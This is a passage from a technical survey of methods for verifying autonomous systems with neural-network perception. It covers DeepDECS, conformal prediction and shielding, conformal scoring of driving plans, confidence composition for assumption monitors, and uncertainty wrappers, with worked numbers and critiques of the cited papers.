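In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) go further by using a program to find the rule. Their method, DeepDECS, runs quick checks on each network output, measures the error rates for each combination of check results, and searches for controllers that meet the requirements.

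The score check passes if the highest score after temperature scaling is at least 0.8, so it sorts scores into two bands. The robustness check passes if no sufficiently small change to the input would change the predicted class.

In the first case study, a simulated robot drives between waypoints while another moving agent may cross its path. At each waypoint, a small network predicts whether the robot and the agent are on a collision course, and the robot either proceeds or waits. The table shows the counts for the score check on 49,000 test cases.

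| True situation | Predicts collision, passes | Predicts collision, fails | Predicts no collision, passes | Predicts no collision, fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 2,302 (0.410) | 2,786 (0.496) | 180 (0.032) | 353 (0.063) |
| No collision course | 1,266 (0.029) | 8,447 (0.195) | 25,095 (0.579) | 8,571 (0.198) |

The brackets give each count's share of its row, which is how Calinescu and colleagues define the probabilities. In their printed example, they instead divide each count by the number of cases with the same check result, which gives 0.93 for the first cell. The resulting values add up to 2 in each row, so they could not serve as probabilities in a Markov chain.

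These counts also show that the score itself would be a poor probability. Every prediction that passed had a score of at least 0.8, but only 65% of the collision predictions that passed were right. A difference in base rates probably explains much of this gap. The paper describes training data with equal numbers of collisions and non-collisions, but only 11% of the test cases were on a collision course. The PRISM model uses a third base rate, 25%. The measured rates can still be used in that model if the cases within each row of the table resemble those the robot will meet.

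In the model, another agent is nearby with probability 0.8, and each wait is followed by a new situation. If the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision, the collision probability calculated from the counts is 2.8%, and the robot waits 0.46 times on average. If it also waits whenever the check fails, the collision probability falls to 1.2%, but the average rises to 0.81 waits. Each wait takes about half as long as the drive to the next waypoint.

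DeepDECS also considers controllers that wait with some probability between 0 and 1. For the robot, it tried probabilities in steps of 0.1 for each combination of prediction and check result, and PRISM analysed each controller. The program discarded controllers with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey. From the rest, it kept those that no other controller beat on both safety and travel time.

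In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses between visual, acoustic and haptic alerts to limit both risk and nuisance over a 45-minute trip. This network's data came from people in a driving simulator.

In both studies, controllers that used either check performed closer to the level possible with perfect perception than controllers that used neither. The robustness check was slightly more useful than the score check for the robot, but the score check was much more useful for the driver. Adding a second check improved results only slightly more. The score check took 0.2 milliseconds, while both checks together took up to 110 milliseconds.

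Calinescu and colleagues also built controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. The predicted results for these controllers differed considerably from their actual results. In the driver study, none of the predicted trade-offs met the requirements.

The DeepDECS paper proves that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore it. Even a check that is always wrong would help, because the controller could reverse its result. However, the theorem treats the measured rates as exact. Each additional check doubles the number of groups into which the test data are split, and a search over many controllers may favour one that benefits from chance errors in a small group. Intervals around the rates would guard against this, but DeepDECS uses plain frequencies. It also assumes that the test data represent the conditions of use,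 which may no longer be true if, for example, the season changes from summer to winter.

### A set of labels instead of a score

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. It needs labelled cases that the network did not train on. For each of these $n$ cases, the engineer computes a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the network's score for the correct label. A high value means that the network gave the correct label little support. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, the engineer sorts these values and takes the one at rank

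$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this value is $q$, the set for a new image contains every label that scores at least $1-q$.

With 19 held-out images and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the 18th smallest value is 0.75, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.25. An image with scores of 0.90 for pedestrian, 0.07 for cyclist and 0.03 for background gets the set {pedestrian}. An image with scores of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 gets {pedestrian, cyclist}.

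The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new image is drawn in the same way as the 19 others, its nonconformity score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20, or 0.9, and in that case the set contains the true label. The argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for an overconfident network too, though a poor network produces larger sets.

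Like calibration, the 90% coverage is an average over all images, so it may not hold at night. Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. If a fifth of the images get all three labels, which always include the true one, and the rest get a single label, then the single labels are right only 87.5% of the time.

### Label sets in a Markov decision process

An MDP can use a set of two labels even though the set gives no probability for either. The labels become an open choice, like the wet and dry road in the earlier example. Suppose a video has three sampled frames with the sets {no face}, {face, no face} and {no face}. The MDP has two possible states for the second frame, with no probabilities assigned to them. For "always no face", the model checker returns a lowest probability of 0 and a highest of 1, so the video remains undecided. For "eventually no face", both are 1.

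The uncertainty about the labels now lies outside the model. If each set misses the true label with probability at most 0.1, the chance that at least one of the three sets does is at most 0.3, even if the errors aren't independent. The result for "eventually no face" therefore holds with at least 70% confidence.

It becomes useless for long videos unless the engineer makes each set more reliable. For 90% confidence over 30 frames, each frame's error rate has to be 0.1/30, or 1 in 300, which requires at least 299 held-out cases because $k$ would otherwise be larger than $n$. The sets also get larger, and more results will be the full range from 0 to 1.

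The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the held-out cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. Consecutive frames usually break this condition because they resemble one another. Even when average coverage is exactly 90%, the sets may be wrong on every frame of one drive in ten and correct on all the others.

One solution is to treat a whole drive as a single case. The engineer records the highest nonconformity score in each of 19 drives of similar length and uses the 18th smallest of these as $q$. The sets then contain the true label in *every* frame of a new drive with probability 0.9, even if its frames depend strongly on one another. This guarantee requires the drives to be exchangeable, and the sets will be larger because $q$ reflects the worst frame of each drive.

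### A shield built from label sets

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, used label sets for the taxiing plane, with a small simulated robot in place of the plane. Their model must cover future journeys, so its state includes the true position. The label set is a random outcome whose frequencies they measured for each position. The model leaves the controller's action open.

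A shield limits this choice. For each position and action, PRISM computes the lowest achievable probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps, assuming perfect perception from then on. An action is acceptable in a position if this probability is at most $\lambda$. When the network returns a set of positions, the shield allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. For example, if the set contains "heading left" and "heading straight", and only the first rules out a left turn, the plane may go straight or turn right. A larger set may leave the plane with no acceptable action.

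Scarbro and colleagues compared this with a shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. Label sets generally reduced the probability of failure. With 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more journeys than with the single-estimate shield, but with coverage of 99% or more, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer. Getting stuck also partly explains the low failure rate at these higher levels, since a stopped robot can't leave the taxiway.

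The measured frequencies come from little data. Of the 5,500 images, 15% were for testing, an average of 55 for each of the 15 positions. Each position can produce many different sets, so the rarer ones may not have appeared.

The abstract describes the result as local safety, but the paper leaves a proof of this to future work. A proof is difficult because the calibration images come from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others. The images it sees are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration images. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalibrating, and repeating, but they haven't tested this.

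They prove that, if perception is perfect and the robot never gets stuck, its probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For the strictest limit they tested, $\lambda = 0.1$, this bound is 0.96 after 30 steps, so it gives almost no information about a journey of that length.

### Conformal scores for plans

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, used conformal prediction to decide when a driving system should look again. Their method gives each object a single label and a lower bound on the probability that the label is right. It sets the cut-off at the second-highest score, so that only the top label remains in the prediction set. The bound is the fraction of held-out cases whose correct label would have passed this cut-off.

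Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for an error rate chosen in advance, but here the rate depends on the image. Suppose 80% of images are clear and get scores of 0.95 and 0.05, and the top label is always right. The other 20% are murky and get scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the top label is right half the time. For a murky image, the cut-off is 0.4. The correct label scores above that for all the clear images and half the murky ones, or 90% of all images. So the method would give 0.90 as a lower bound on the probability that a murky image's top label is right, when the actual probability is 0.5.

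The result can still help rank images. Bhatt and colleagues used 3,000 objects in 542 simulated images for calibration and had the system look again whenever the bound was below 0.7. This raised the average bound from 0.84 to 0.94 on 50 real driving scenes. The system therefore obtained images with more decisive scores, but the increase doesn't directly show that it recognised more objects.

They also scored a vision-language model's plans, such as "wait for the light to turn green, then turn right". An ordinary model checker tested plans against ten rules, including "always wait if there is a pedestrian". The plans that passed became training data for the vision-language model. Training on plans from clear images raised the average probability of following the rules from 0.32 to 0.96, compared with 0.93 when the training data also included plans from unclear images.

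Model checking was too slow to run on every plan while driving, so the system instead used the model's confidence that its plan followed the rules, calibrated on earlier verification results. Four of the 50 plans broke a rule, and all four scored below the threshold of 0.7, so rejecting low-scoring plans would have reduced violations from 8% to zero. The filter is promising, but the test was small. Even if all the other 46 plans had been accepted, zero violations in 46 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of 6%.

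Conformal prediction can also address errors in the formula. A translation into temporal logic can lose the order of events, as in the video question about tree branches. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) apply conformal prediction to such translations, and *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) applies it to learning formulas from data. These methods work on the formula, which describes what the system should do, so they can't correct a detector's errors.

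Two other works deal with perception itself. *Proof-of-Perception* (2026) attaches a conformal set to each step of a multimodal model's reasoning and uses more computation on steps that are still ambiguous. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses error bounds that vary with the system's state. Scarbro and colleagues credit earlier work of this kind with less conservative safety guarantees, since a single bound for all states must allow for the worst one.

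### Confidence that a proof still applies

A proof of safety depends on assumptions about the world, which may fail during a drive. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) estimate at run time how likely the assumptions are to hold. They verify the system under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that turns recent observations into a confidence between 0 and 1, and calibrate it with Platt scaling. Finally, they combine the confidences into one number for the whole proof.

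One of their case studies is the hill-climbing car that Peper and colleagues also used. The proof assumes a suitable combination of starting position and sensor noise, and a hill that isn't too steep. One monitor estimates the starting position and noise from the car's movements. The other tests whether the last six observations fit the equations of motion for the gentler hill.

Multiplying the two confidences is only one of the options they tested. The table shows how well each confidence predicted whether the system would be safe, for the car and for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The overestimate is the largest amount by which the average confidence in any of ten bins exceeded the observed frequency. A negative value means the confidence was too low in every bin.

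| Confidence | ECE, car | Overestimate, car | ECE, vehicle | Overestimate, vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
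| Sequential Bayes | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

The product and logistic regression were better calibrated than the individual monitors. Sequential Bayes did worse than either monitor for the car, and three of the five combinations did worse than the first monitor for the underwater vehicle, so the abstract's claim that combined monitors are better calibrated than their parts does not hold for every combination. Logistic regression did best overall, but it needs data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. With the product, an engineer can develop each monitor separately.

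Ruchkin and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the error. If each monitor is off by at most 0.05 at every confidence level and its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ECE of the product is at most about 0.14. This bound relies on several independence conditions, which they found to be approximately true in their studies. Their bound on overestimates is much looser, at 0.25 even for two perfectly calibrated monitors. That is too loose to support a claim about rare accidents.

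These limits concern the assumptions, but the system may be safe even when an assumption fails, so the combined confidence can be much lower than the probability of safety. Because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, the combined confidence can't overestimate the probability of safety by more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold. An engineer who only wants to avoid false reassurance therefore needs less evidence than one who wants an accurate probability.

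### Error rates from outside the network

The uncertainty wrappers of Michael Kläs and colleagues are separate programs that estimate the chance of an error from conditions such as rain, darkness or the size of a traffic sign in the image. They don't need the network's confidence score. A decision tree divides labelled test cases into groups with similar conditions, and each group gets an upper confidence limit on its error rate.

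Suppose the network makes no errors on 400 large signs in clear weather and 8 errors on 200 small signs in rain. The 95% upper limits on the error rate are about 0.7% for the clear group and 7% for the rainy one. When the car approaches a small sign in rain, the wrapper returns an error probability of 7%, even if the network scores its answer at 0.99. The original design also checks whether the car is still in the kind of place for which the network was tested. The method that Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested on series of traffic-sign images extends this approach by adding features of the earlier images.

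A wrapper can work without access to a network's internal values, and people can read its groups and judge whether they make sense. But it needs a reliable way to measure the conditions, and it can't distinguish between cases in the same group. For example, it can't tell clean signs from muddy ones if it has no measure of mud.

### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it promises |
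|---|---|---|
| Score bands | Labelled frames for each true state, enough to fill every band | A satisfaction probability based on measured rates |
| DeepDECS | Labelled cases for every combination of check results, and a model of the rest of the system | Controllers that meet the requirements in that model |
| Conformal prediction | Held-out labelled cases exchangeable with the new ones | Sets that contain the true label at a chosen average rate |
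| Confidence composition | A proof under explicit assumptions, and labelled data for each monitor | A limit on the calibration error of the combined confidence |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Labelled cases with recorded conditions | An upper limit on the average error rate in each group |

Only score bands and DeepDECS directly give a probability for a whole drive before it happens. An engineer can get one from the other three methods by treating their outputs as observations and counting how often each occurs in each true state, as Scarbro and colleagues did with label sets. The satisfaction probability then depends on the accuracy of these counts, not on the method's original guarantee. For example, a label set that contains the truth only 80% of the time, instead of the intended 95%, is still a valid observation if the model uses the measured 80%.
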